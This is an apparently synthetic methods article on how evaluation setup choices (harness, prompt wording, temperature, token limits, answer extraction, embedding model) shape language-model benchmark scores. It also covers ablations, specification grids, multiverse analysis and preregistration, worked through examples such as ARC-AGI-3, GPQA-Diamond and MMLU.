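# Testing and reporting prompt wording, generation length and embedding choice in language-model evaluation

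## What produces a language model's score, and what an ablation tests

A language model is a program that continues text. An evaluation gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores its output. Developers report these scores when they announce new models, and regulators and safety researchers use them to judge what a model can do. The score depends on both the model and the evaluation setup, which consists of the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings, the amount of text the model may write, the tools it may use and the rule for scoring its output. A design choice is any part of this setup that could reasonably have been different.

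A result from November 2026 shows how much one design choice can change a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made up of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) named OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the first to score 100%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported a score of 70.3% for the same model on the same benchmark. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

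ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, uses two harnesses, which it explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report on the previous Astra model. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features built by the model's developer. For Astra, these preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. Astra scored 70.3% with the Standard harness and 100% with the Provider Adapter harness, and both scores are public and labeled.

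### One question through the pipeline

A single multiple-choice question is easier to follow step by step than a game with many turns, so we use one as the example here. Which of these elements has the highest first ionisation energy (the energy it takes to pull one electron off an atom): (A) sodium, (B) magnesium, (C) aluminium or (D) silicon? The answer is D.

The evaluator first wraps the question in a prompt template, the fixed text that goes around every question in the test. The template might tell the model to think step by step and to finish with the word "Answer" and a letter. Some setups also add a system message, a standing instruction placed before everything else. The wording isn't standardized. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that four popular code libraries each use a different template for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard four-option science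 questions. The evaluator may also put a few solved questions before the real one to show the model the expected format, and must then choose how many to include, which ones, and in what order.

The model reads the prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a number z, which is higher the better that token fits as the next one. Software turns these numbers into probabilities, draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature, T, controls the draw:

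probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the model's answer letter can only be "D" or "B", and z is 2 higher for "D". The model writes "D" 88% of the time at temperature 1 and 98% of the time at temperature 0.5. As T approaches 0, the probability of "D" approaches 100%. Epoch AI found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 in the same libraries.

The reply runs until the model produces an end marker or reaches the token limit. A reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, can reach the limit before it gives an answer, leaving nothing to score. The open model gpt-oss 120B needs a limit above 32,000 tokens to run GPQA-Diamond properly, and Epoch AI had to drop several hosting companies from its test because their limits were too low.

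Next, code searches the reply for the answer. For GPQA-Diamond, it typically uses a regular expression, a pattern that matches text such as "Answer: D". A reply that ends "so it must be silicon" gets no credit, even when silicon is correct, unless the pattern allows for that phrasing.

Finally, the scorer turns the answer into a number. Here it only has to check for the letter D. Coding benchmarks run the model's program against a suite of tests. For free text, evaluators often use a judge model, a second language model that reads and grades the answer, and the choice of judge can change the score substantially. Evaluators can also use an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is then the similarity between the vectors for the answer and a reference text.

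Log-likelihood scoring is a common method that requires no generated text. The evaluator feeds the model the question followed by each option in turn, adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the option's tokens, and takes the option with the highest total as the answer. Temperature, token limit and answer extraction therefore have no effect, but the length of the options matters. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so extra tokens can never raise the total, and long options tend to lose unless the evaluator corrects for length.

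The benchmark score is the average over all the questions. Tests of agents, in which the model acts over many steps, wrap this whole sequence in a harness (also called a scaffold), which supplies the tools and its own prompts and sampling settings. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness shifts scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

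The service used to access a model can also affect its score. The developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a test in which a second model plays the user, differed by 23 percentage points between its own programming interface and the generic one. When Epoch AI ran open models through different hosting companies, some of the companies returned errors or empty replies. If an evaluator marks those as wrong answers, the score partly reflects the host's failures.

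### Two uses of ablation

An ablation is a controlled comparison in which researchers change one or more design choices, hold the rest fixed, and see what effect this has. The word comes from surgery, where it means removing tissue. Machine-learning researchers borrowed it for experiments that remove part of a system to see whether that part contributes anything.

OpenAI ran a test of that kind in July 2026, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model could see which block it had moved but not why. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the conversation once the total passed about 175,000 characters, as Noqta, a technology site, explains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a rerun that kept the reasoning and summarised old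 material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Memory clearly contributes a lot to the score, but both settings changed between the two runs. Measuring how much each one contributes would take two more runs, each with only one of the settings on.

The other use of ablation matters more to anyone judging an evaluation. The evaluator varies an incidental setting to find out whether a conclusion still holds. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures and got average scores between 74% and 80%. Repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much, so the test gave no sign that the wording or the temperature mattered. It could easily have missed a small effect, because with 198 questions, one run at 77% has a standard error of about three points.

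A large drop in score after removing a component therefore suggests that the component matters, whereas a similar drop after rewording the instructions casts doubt on conclusions drawn from the original wording.

Whether a setting is incidental depends on the question, and people disagree about it. The Decoder reported OpenAI's argument that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model, and ARC Prize's reply that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI has a point, because the Standard harness is also a setup, and a bare interface may lower one model's score more than another's. But Epoch AI warns that tuning the harness to each model invites developers to optimise for the test and makes their scores hard to compare, so OpenAI's point is not enough to justify letting each developer choose its own harness.

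"Hold the rest fixed" also limits what an ablation can show. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts) in both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
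| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Varying reasoning effort changes the score by about three points in the Provider Adapter harness and by 45 points in the Standard harness. An evaluator who tested only the Provider Adapter harness would conclude that effort hardly matters. The spread there is smaller partly because scores near 100% have no room to rise. In general, the effect of one setting can depend on the value of another, so an ablation shows a setting's effect only at the values the evaluator held fixed for the others. The table also shows that no reasoning beats low reasoning by almost 18 points in the Standard harness. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so a reader cannot tell from these figures alone whether this is a real quirk of the model or the result of an unlucky run.

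### Three kinds of claim

People use benchmark scores to back up claims of very different strength, and each kind needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is that a model got a certain score under one setup, for example that GPT-6.2 Astra got 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness. It needs a full description of the setup and the number of runs behind the score. ARC Prize documents its tests fairly well. Its configuration files record the model, the reasoning level and the token limits, its testing code is open, and it discloses any use of extra tools. A single run doesn't show how much the score might differ on a second run.

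To rank models, an evaluator must either run them all through the same setup or show that the order holds across the setups a reasonable evaluator might have picked. Faisal reports that on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon at 49.8%. With provider adapters, Astra scores 100% and Argon 97.5%. Comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 81.2% would put Astra first, although Fable leads when both use the Standard harness. With adapters, Fable could at best tie Astra, so which model is better at ARC-AGI-3 may depend on the harness. The gap between Astra and Argon also changes, from 20.5 points in the Standard harness to 2.5 with adapters.

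This kind of mistake spreads easily. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many outlets compared its score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first score came from the Provider Adapter harness and the second from the Standard one, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, so the mismatched comparison exaggerated an improvement that was still huge.

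Smaller settings can also change a ranking. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Fable 5.2 leads an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis at its maximum reasoning setting but ties with its rivals one setting lower. Close rankings need an estimate of chance variation, which few papers give. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmark articles, 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

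The most ambitious claims are about a general ability or tendency, such as that a model can plan or that it flatters its users. A score is only indirect evidence for such a claim. The result has to hold when the setup changes, and there has to be a reason to think that the test tasks represent that ability or tendency. Ulurmak and Kurban note that sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with the user against the evidence, varies with how researchers construct the task. A result from a single wording is therefore weak evidence about the habit in general.

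ARC Prize counts GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score as real progress but not as proof of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the world. ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, but that result comes from the Provider Adapter harness at maximum reasoning effort. More ablations could show whether Astra stays this efficient in a simpler setup. Tests on other tasks are needed to show whether skill at puzzle games carries over to work such as running a warehouse.

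### Reproduction and replication

An ablation deliberately changes the setup, while reproductions and replications try to keep it the same. A reproduction reruns the original code on the original data, and a replication runs the study again from its published description, though some fields swap the two terms. A reproduction can catch bugs and reporting errors. However, it also repeats any unusual choice in the original code, so it cannot show whether the result depended on that choice.

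The line between reproduction and replication is often hard to draw for language models. Anyone can download the ARC-AGI-3 testing code, but the games behind the main leaderboard are not public, so outsiders can reproduce only results on the public games. The original GPQA-Diamond code is available, but hardly anyone runs it. Evaluators write their own version inside a larger testing library, so most published GPQA-Diamond scores are closer to replications. Epoch AI finds that developers' scores on this benchmark match independent runs.

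A replication that gets a different result is harder to interpret. The original result may have been a fluke, or its description may have left out a setting that affects the score, in which case the second team changed that setting without knowing it and in effect ran an ablation.

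## Listing the design choices and deciding which to vary

To describe a setup fully, an evaluator first has to notice all of its settings. It is best to do this before the first full run, when nobody knows which option gives the more welcome result. The evaluator states the claim, lists every design choice, and marks each one as fixed, tuned or varied, with a reason.

The evaluator states the claim first because it determines which design choices are incidental. Suppose an evaluator thinks that model A writes more varied short stories than model B. They plan to ask each model for ten stories on each of 50 subjects, turn the stories into vectors with an embedding model, and measure how similar the stories on the same subject are. "More varied" is too vague to test, so the evaluator makes the claim more specific: when a user asks in English for a short story on a given subject, without asking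 for originality, the stories from one named version of model A are less alike than those from one named version of model B. This claim covers the prompts "Write a short story about a lighthouse" and "Tell me a short story about a lighthouse", but not "Write the most original lighthouse story you can", because that prompt asks for originality.

### How many choices a simple test contains

GPQA-Diamond has fixed questions and fixed answers, so it ought to leave an evaluator little to decide. Yet the four libraries that Epoch AI compared differ in their instructions, system messages and default temperatures:

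| Library | Instructions to the model | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | Asks for the correct answer and ends with "Let's think step by step" | None | 0 for hosted models |
| simple-evals | Asks for step-by-step thinking and a last line with "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss | Gives the question first, then asks for a letter as the final answer | None | 1 |
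| openbench | Asks for the same last line as simple-evals, but not for step-by-step thinking | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

The system message in simple-evals depends on the model, which is easy to overlook. Older GPT models get a generic sentence, two Claude models get a long system prompt, and reasoning models get no system message. Comparing one of those Claude models with a reasoning model therefore changes the system message as well as the model.

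The evaluator also has to set the reasoning effort, the token limit, the time limit, the number of runs, the pattern used to extract the answer and the rule for handling failed requests. When Epoch AI compared hosting companies, it retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. For its public leaderboard, it normally makes sure that no errors remain before it reports a score. Both rules suit their purpose, but on an unreliable host they would give the same model different scores.

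Many of these choices may not matter. The spread from 74% to 80% in Epoch AI's gpt-oss test was not statistically significant. Epoch AI thinks that the prompt usually has a small effect on modern reasoning models in simple tests like GPQA-Diamond, but that it mattered more for older models and still matters in tests of agents.

Other choices look minor but have large effects on the score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had the open model Qwen3-8B answer 1,319 grade-school maths problems once, then scored the same answers with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in the reply gave an accuracy of 90.4%, taking the number after a set marker gave 87.9%, and searching for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.6%. The phrase search often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

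### Where to get the list

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a good starting point. The paper is about behavioural experiments that use AI agents as participants, but most of its 31 entries apply to any evaluation. They fall into seven groups:

- **Model:** family, version, sampling settings, the amount of computation allowed, and whether to use a fine-tuned model.
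- **Scaffold and environment:** memory, tools, system messages, the number of agents, and how many requests run at once.
- **Prompt:** wording, solved examples, length of context, retrieved documents, and the order of the instructions.
- **Experimental design:** tasks, test items, and samples per condition.
- **Response processing:** answer extraction, refusals, what counts as a valid response, and retries.
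- **Analysis:** outcome measure, averaging, statistical test, adjustments, number of comparisons, and exclusions.
- **Reporting:** selective reporting, passing off a later idea as the original hypothesis, and undisclosed pilot studies.

The entries under reporting are bad practices more than settings, but they are a useful reminder to keep a record of everything tried.

No ready-made list of design choices is complete. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites a study of data analyses by AI agents in which about a third of the 1,120 decisions the researchers recovered fell outside their fixed taxonomy. Vaccaro's list, for example, omits the inference engine, the software that runs an open model on a particular machine. Verma cites a comparison of five engines in which one reasoning model's accuracy on maths problems varied by 16.6 percentage points with the same weights, prompts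 and hardware.

Balaji and colleagues use the term "silent decision" for a decision that appears in the code but not in the write-up. The best way to catch these is to go through the code from the prompt to the final average and write down every setting, including those left at their defaults.

### Fixed, tuned or varied

The claim fixes a design choice if changing that choice would change the question being tested. In the story test, the claim fixes the two model versions, the language and the kind of request.

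Tuning is appropriate when some values of a design choice plainly break the measurement. For example, a token limit can cut stories off halfway, or an extraction rule can pick up intermediate sums instead of the final answer. Verma recommends raising the token limit on a separate set of questions until the score levels off and almost no replies are cut short. Verma also recommends checking the extraction rule against answers labelled by hand.

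Evaluators should tune settings on separate data, because otherwise they may pick settings that happen to suit the test questions. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) tried four prompts at six temperatures and chose a combination for each model, using 100 problems from its own evaluation set. To check whether this had affected the main results, it then recomputed them on the other 985 problems, and no figure changed by more than 0.007. The overlap therefore did little harm, but no one could have known that in advance.

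Information can leak between sets of tasks even when they are properly split. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, built add-ons for a coding agent that writes input files for scientific simulators. They used 18 tasks to write a cheat sheet for the agent, 17 to choose among versions of the system and 10 for the final test. An early cheat sheet contained file names from 13 of the 17 selection tasks, so they added an automatic check for leaks.

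In the program-induction study, no prompt was best for every model, so a single shared prompt would have favoured some models. Tuning a prompt for each model avoids this, but only if every model gets the same number of attempts.

The choices to vary are those that the claim doesn't settle and on which reasonable evaluators could differ. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), a study of systems that route each question to one of several models, specifies in advance three prompt templates with the same meaning and requires its conclusions to hold across all three. The plan keeps the scoring of unreadable answers fixed. They count as wrong, because dropping them would let a model raise its average by giving unreadable answers to hard questions.

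For the story test, the marks might look like this:

| Design choice | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions, language, kind of request | Fixed | Another option would test another claim |
| Token limit | Tuned | Pilot stories on other subjects show how much room a story needs |
| Code that removes openings such as "Here is your story" | Tuned | A person can check its mistakes by hand |
| Wording of the request | Varied | The claim covers any plain request |
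| Continuation length (how many tokens of each story to score) | Varied | There is no standard length |
| Embedding model | Varied | Several are in common use, and none of them defines similarity |
| Temperature | Varied | The claim doesn't mention it, and users run models at different settings |

The budget will rule out some variation. If the evaluator can afford only one hosting company, they should list the choice of host as untested and narrow their claim accordingly.

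### One change at a time, or a grid

With 5 prompts, 3 lengths, 3 embedding models and 2 temperatures, the story test has 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 90 possible setups, which together form the specification grid. Adding a second system message would double the grid to 180 setups.

The compute needed grows more slowly than the number of combinations. Only the prompt and the temperature affect what the model writes, so each language model has to produce ten sets of stories. The evaluator can save the full stories, cut them to each length and run all three embedding models on the same text. Rescoring saved text takes little compute, so it makes sense to test every combination of choices like length and embedding model.

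Changing one choice at a time requires far fewer setups than testing every combination. It takes a baseline plus 4 other prompts, 2 other lengths, 2 other embedding models and 1 other temperature, or 10 setups in total. This works well unless two choices interact, as reasoning effort and the harness did for GPT-6 Astra.

Verma found that the scoring method and the prompt format interact on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Evaluators can score the model's written answers or use log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model gives the options. The prompt can be plain text or use the model's chat template, which adds markers for the turns of a conversation. Written answers with the chat template scored 77.2% without solved examples and 75.2% with five. Log-likelihood scoring with plain text gave 75.8%. But when Verma combined the chat template with a method that reads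 the probability of the answer letter at the start of the reply, the score fell to 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the letter did not reliably come first.

An evaluator might start with plain text and written answers, then change one thing at a time. They would test the chat template with written answers, and plain text with probabilities. Both work, so the evaluator would miss the failure that occurs when the chat template is combined with probabilities. The size of the problem also depends on the model, with a gap between the two scoring methods of 56 points for the Qwen model, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B.

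An interaction matters most when it involves the things being compared. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) compares decoding methods for diffusion language models, which can fill in several tokens at once rather than strictly from left to right. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the prompt template. This is a ranking reversal, meaning that a different method comes out ahead when a design choice changes. Testing a single template would not have revealed it. The story test therefore needs to run both models in every setup and track the difference between their results.

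A partial grid, which tests only some combinations of the design choices, is a compromise. Ho and colleagues had four add-ons to test: a documentation search, a cheat sheet, a checking tool the agent could call, and a compulsory check at the end. Each could be on or off, giving 16 combinations. They point out that if two add-ons help only in combination, adding either one alone shows no gain. Removing either one from the full system shows a loss, but makes each look responsible for the whole gain.

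They ran eight combinations. Each add-on was on in four and off in four, and each pair of add-ons appeared twice in each of the four possible on/off settings. On the selection tasks, the four combinations with the documentation search averaged 0.880 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, and the four without it averaged 0.917, so the search seems to have made the agent slightly worse.

With only this half of the grid, an evaluator can't distinguish an interaction between the search and the compulsory check from one between the cheat sheet and the checking tool. If the results show signs of an interaction, the evaluator has to run some of the missing combinations to find out which pair is responsible.

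### Multiverse analysis and padded grids

Psychologists have used grids like this for a decade to test their own data analysis. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen and colleagues (2016) proposed that researchers run their analysis on every reasonable version of the processed data instead of picking one. The resulting distribution of answers shows how much the conclusion depends on arbitrary choices.

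Cassee and Feldt (2025), in *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, reanalyzed a published study that one of them had co-written on how automated testing affects code review. They varied nine decisions, which gave 3,072 analyses of the same data, and only six matched the original findings. In 2% of cases, rounding the numbers differently changed the outcome.

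Counting only the six matches makes the study look more fragile than it was, because an analysis had to agree with the original on four hypotheses to count as a match. For each of the two hypotheses about comments, roughly 20% of analyses agreed with the original. All six matches grouped the data into 45-day periods, whereas the original used 30-day periods, so the rerun may also have differed from the original in some other way.

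Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) argue in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that a large grid can also hide a real effect if it includes poor options. If each of five choices has two options, one clearly better than the other, only 1 of the 32 combinations (about 3%) uses the better option for all five.

They demonstrated this with simulated data on 300 patients, in which inflammation raised depression with a true effect of 0.20. Nineteen ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers gave 1,216 analyses. The median effect was 0.01, and only 27% of the results were statistically significant. Much of the underestimation came from controlling for fatigue, which half of the analyses did. In the simulation, both inflammation and depression cause fatigue. Among equally tired patients, those with less inflammation therefore tend to be more depressed,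 which hides the real effect or even reverses it.

The same thing can easily happen with language models. The average of Verma's four MMLU scores is 62%, far from any score a working setup produced. Including the broken setup in a grid would make the model look worse, and more sensitive to the setup, than it is.

Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend sorting the options before running anything. Options that should be equally good belong in the same grid. If one is clearly better, the evaluator should drop the other. If nobody can tell whether one is better, the evaluator should analyse them separately and treat the results as exploratory. In *Multicurious*, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) add that evaluators should also check combinations, because two options can each be fine but not work together. For example, if one of the three embedding models in the story test can't read text as long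 as the longest setting, the evaluator has to remove 10 of the 90 setups. For grids that are still too large to run, Short, Breznau and colleagues point to software that draws a sample of the setups.

Vaccaro's demonstration shows why this sorting matters. Vaccaro tests 2,430 setups for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. The results range from a reverse effect to one well above the human range, and Vaccaro concludes that a researcher could pick setups to support almost any claim. That is true, but the setups cover nine models, five questions and three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer. Anchoring may really differ between models or questions, so only part of the spread comes from arbitrary choices.

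Sorting the options gives the evaluator room to cheat. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) notes that a researcher can still add or leave out options selectively, and proposes having many people help decide which to include. A small team can at least write down a reason for each exclusion before seeing any results.

### What a dated plan prevents

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the results. Researchers using Vaccaro's template list the exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, the rules for refusals and unreadable answers, and the planned analysis. If they vary the setup, they have to list all the variants in advance and report every one. They also have to disclose how many prompts and models they tried in the pilot. The plan can include conditional rules, such as switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds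 90%.

Such a plan lets readers notice if an evaluator drops an awkward prompt or switches to a measure that makes the results look better. Vaccaro cites evidence that, in research on people, preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting could explain this, but researchers who preregister may also work differently from others.

Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration is worth much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to keep trying setups until one works. This seems right. Sceptical readers can cheaply run other prompts themselves, but few will, and published code shows only the setup the researchers ended up with.

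Preregistration can't stop someone from experimenting for weeks and then registering whatever worked. Requiring researchers to disclose pilots makes hiding them a lie instead of an omission, but it still relies on honesty. Preregistration also doesn't make a result robust. Short and colleagues point out that the result of a preregistered study with a single analysis may still depend on that analysis. Similarly, a plan with one prompt yields a trustworthy result about only that prompt. The solution is to preregister the grid and the rule for combining its results.

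A plan can commit the evaluator to a mistake. If the code that removes openings from the stories fails on model B, the evaluator should fix it, say so, and report the scores before and after the fix.

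## Varying the wording and format of the prompt

Prompt sensitivity is how much a score moves when an evaluator rewords or reformats the prompt without changing the task. Published estimates range from almost nothing to more than 70 percentage points. Models differ in sensitivity, but much of the spread comes from how researchers built their prompt variants and scored the replies.

### Five kinds of change

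Evaluators can change a prompt in five main ways:

- Rewording replaces words or rearranges sentences, in the instructions or in the question itself.
- Formatting changes the layout, such as line breaks, capitals, quotation marks around the question, or the character between solved examples.
- Answer labels and order can change too, for example from letters to numbers, or with the last option first.
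- Typos include misspelled words, words run together and words split in two.
- Added context is text that the question doesn't need, such as a role for the model to play or a remark that the answer matters a lot to the user.

Take the question about ionisation energy again. Three variants of it might look like this:

| Version | Text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Which of these elements has the highest first ionisation energy: (A) sodium, (B) magnesium, (C) aluminium or (D) silicon? | D |
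| Reworded | Of the following elements, which one has the greatest first ionisation energy? (A) sodium, (B) magnesium, (C) aluminium, (D) silicon | D |
| Relabelled | Which of these elements has the highest first ionisation energy: (1) sodium, (2) magnesium, (3) aluminium or (4) silicon? | 4 |
| With typos | Which of thse elements has the hihgest first ionisation enregy: (A) sodium, (B) magnesium, (C) aluminium or (D) silicon? | D |

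The answer key has to list 4 as the correct answer to the relabelled version. If the evaluator forgets to update it, the results will show a large, false drop in accuracy.

The five kinds are worth keeping apart because they affect models differently. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied changes like these to existing benchmarks. The worst of their typo and spacing changes lowered the scores of GPT-5 and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B by about nine points each. Putting quotation marks around the prompt lowered GPT-5's score by less than one point and Llama's by almost 22. If an evaluator had mixed both kinds of change into one set, the average would not have shown the effect of either kind.

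Changes can also interact. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes at once to the open model Qwen3-8B, some pairs lowered its MMLU accuracy by up to about 45 points, far more than single changes did. The order of the two changes also affected the result. An evaluator should therefore start with one change per variant, then add some combinations if real prompts are likely to contain several changes.

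### Checking that the question is still the same

A variant is valid only if the original correct answer is still correct. Romanou and colleagues also require that the variant keep all the information needed to reach that answer. They checked the four changes most likely to make a variant invalid: typos, deleted function words (such as "of" and "to"), merged words and split words. Three experts marked 35 samples for each combination of change and benchmark. A judge model then marked 100 per combination, or 2,400 in total, and found only five failures. These included split phrases such as "greater than" and missing prepositions that left the relation between two quantities unclear. The judge and the experts agreed on 94% of the samples that both had marked.

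Deleting the word "first" from the ionisation question would give it two defensible answers, because silicon has the highest first ionisation energy of the four elements but sodium has by far the highest second ionisation energy.

A variant can also keep the same correct answer but change what the question tests. "Which of these atoms needs the most energy to lose one electron?" has the same answer as the original but doesn't test whether the model knows what ionisation energy is. It would be a poor variant for a chemistry exam, because a higher score could just mean the question was easier.

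The opposite happened in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, where Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) told a language model to replace words with synonyms but keep technical terms. One of their examples is an MMLU question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow's view that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", is the name of Maslow's theory, but the rewrite changed it to "Ladder of necessities". It also changed one of the wrong options, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". A student who knows the theory could probably still work out the answer, but the question is now harder. The paper reports no human check of the rewrites, so it is unclear how many other questions lost their technical terms.

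Varying the prompt needs extra care when the task is to write code. Romanou and colleagues found that splitting words in a programming prompt sharply lowered scores because models copied the stray spaces into their programs, which then didn't run, even though the logic was often fine. Whether this counts against the model depends on whether it should have copied the split names exactly or repaired them, which the prompt didn't specify.

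A sensible check is to have two people who didn't write the variants compare a random sample of each kind with the originals. They should mark whether the correct answer has changed and whether the question has become easier or harder. The evaluator then repairs or drops the bad variants and reports how many there were. Decisions about which variants to repair or drop, like any others about what to include, must be made before anyone sees the scores.

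### Drawing variants from a stated population

Valid prompt variants can still mislead if an evaluator picks them by hand. Five hand-picked prompts can show that the score changes with the prompt, but not how much it changes across the prompts the claim covers. To estimate that, the evaluator has to define that set of prompts and sample from it at random.

In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues listed options for five parts of a multiple-choice prompt: six styles of answer label, seven separators between the answers, six orders of the answers, 13 wordings of the instructions, and either zero or five solved examples. This gives 6 × 7 × 6 × 13 × 2 = 6,552 prompts for every question. An evaluator who can't run that many can build as many as they can run by choosing an option for each part at random, then publish the lists and the random seed.

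The lists also need weights. The answer labels in *DOVE*, for instance, include Greek letters, and if every style is equally likely, a quiz with Greek letters counts as much as one with A to D. Equal weights are fine for finding out what can go wrong, but they are a bad way to estimate the score a typical user would see. Similarly, the default typo setting in *Brittlebench* gives every word a 50% chance of being misspelled, and few people misspell that many words. For a claim about ordinary users, it would be better to collect real requests and copy their wording and rate of typos.

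Language models can paraphrase prompts easily, but they may not write like users. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the benchmark questions, and Llama-3.1-8B scored up to three points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals. They suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by tidying up the language. Including paraphrases written by people would help show whether this is happening.

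How many variants to draw depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A dozen can be enough to estimate an average and a typical spread. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used 12 templates and, on one benchmark, got similar results with more than 100. Finding rare failures takes more. If 5% of the prompts in the population make a model fail, 12 random draws will miss all of them 54% of the time (0.95^12 = 0.54). It takes 45 draws to have a 90% chance of including at least one.

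The set should also include the benchmark's original prompt, but there is no reason to think that prompt is typical. Habba and colleagues compared scores from MMLU's original instructions with the average over their other prompts. For the open model Mistral-7B, the original instructions gave a score more than one standard deviation above the average in 35 of the 57 subjects, so a leaderboard that used only those instructions would have overstated the model's typical performance.

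### How far scores move

The most famous figure comes from Sclar and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that formatting could change a model's score by up to 76 points. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites it as one of many similar results. The 76 points is a maximum over a set of tasks, and the models tested are now more than three years old, so it is weak evidence of how much a current model's score is likely to change.

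Su and colleagues studied an even smaller change: the separator between solved examples in a prompt, which is usually a line break. They tried 30 separators, including the line break, comma, hash sign and question mark, and changed nothing else. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, still varied by 16 points. GPT-4o scored 79% with one separator and 33% with another.

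There are several reasons not to generalise from these striking numbers. Su and colleagues put the examples and the question in the model's chat template and scored the open models by log-likelihood. Scores in Verma's MMLU test collapsed with a very similar combination. Llama-3.1-8B got 52% with its best separator in Su and colleagues' test, whereas Kostić and colleagues got 63% from the same model with no solved examples. Su and colleagues' setup therefore seems to have been a bad one for this model whichever separator they used.

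The API for GPT-4o didn't provide the probabilities, so Su and colleagues extracted its answers from text, using their own pattern after the standard one failed to parse the replies. GPT-4o scored between 65% and 79% with 27 of the 30 separators. The other three (the exclamation mark, colon and question mark) account for most of the 46-point spread. Only reading the replies would show whether GPT-4o got the questions wrong or answered in a form that the pattern missed.

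Su and colleagues also write that the choice of separator can put any model in the lead. Their full MMLU results support this only if the separator can differ between models. When all three small models use the same separator, Qwen leads with 25 separators, Gemma with five and Llama with none. The choice of separator can still reverse the order of Qwen and Gemma, which is worrying because the ordinary line break is one of the five that put Gemma first.

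The effect isn't always large. In the same paper, a three-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on public instruction data varied by only about one point on MMLU across the 30 separators. Adding a line to the prompt that names the separator is an easy partial remedy, and it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 50% to 64%.

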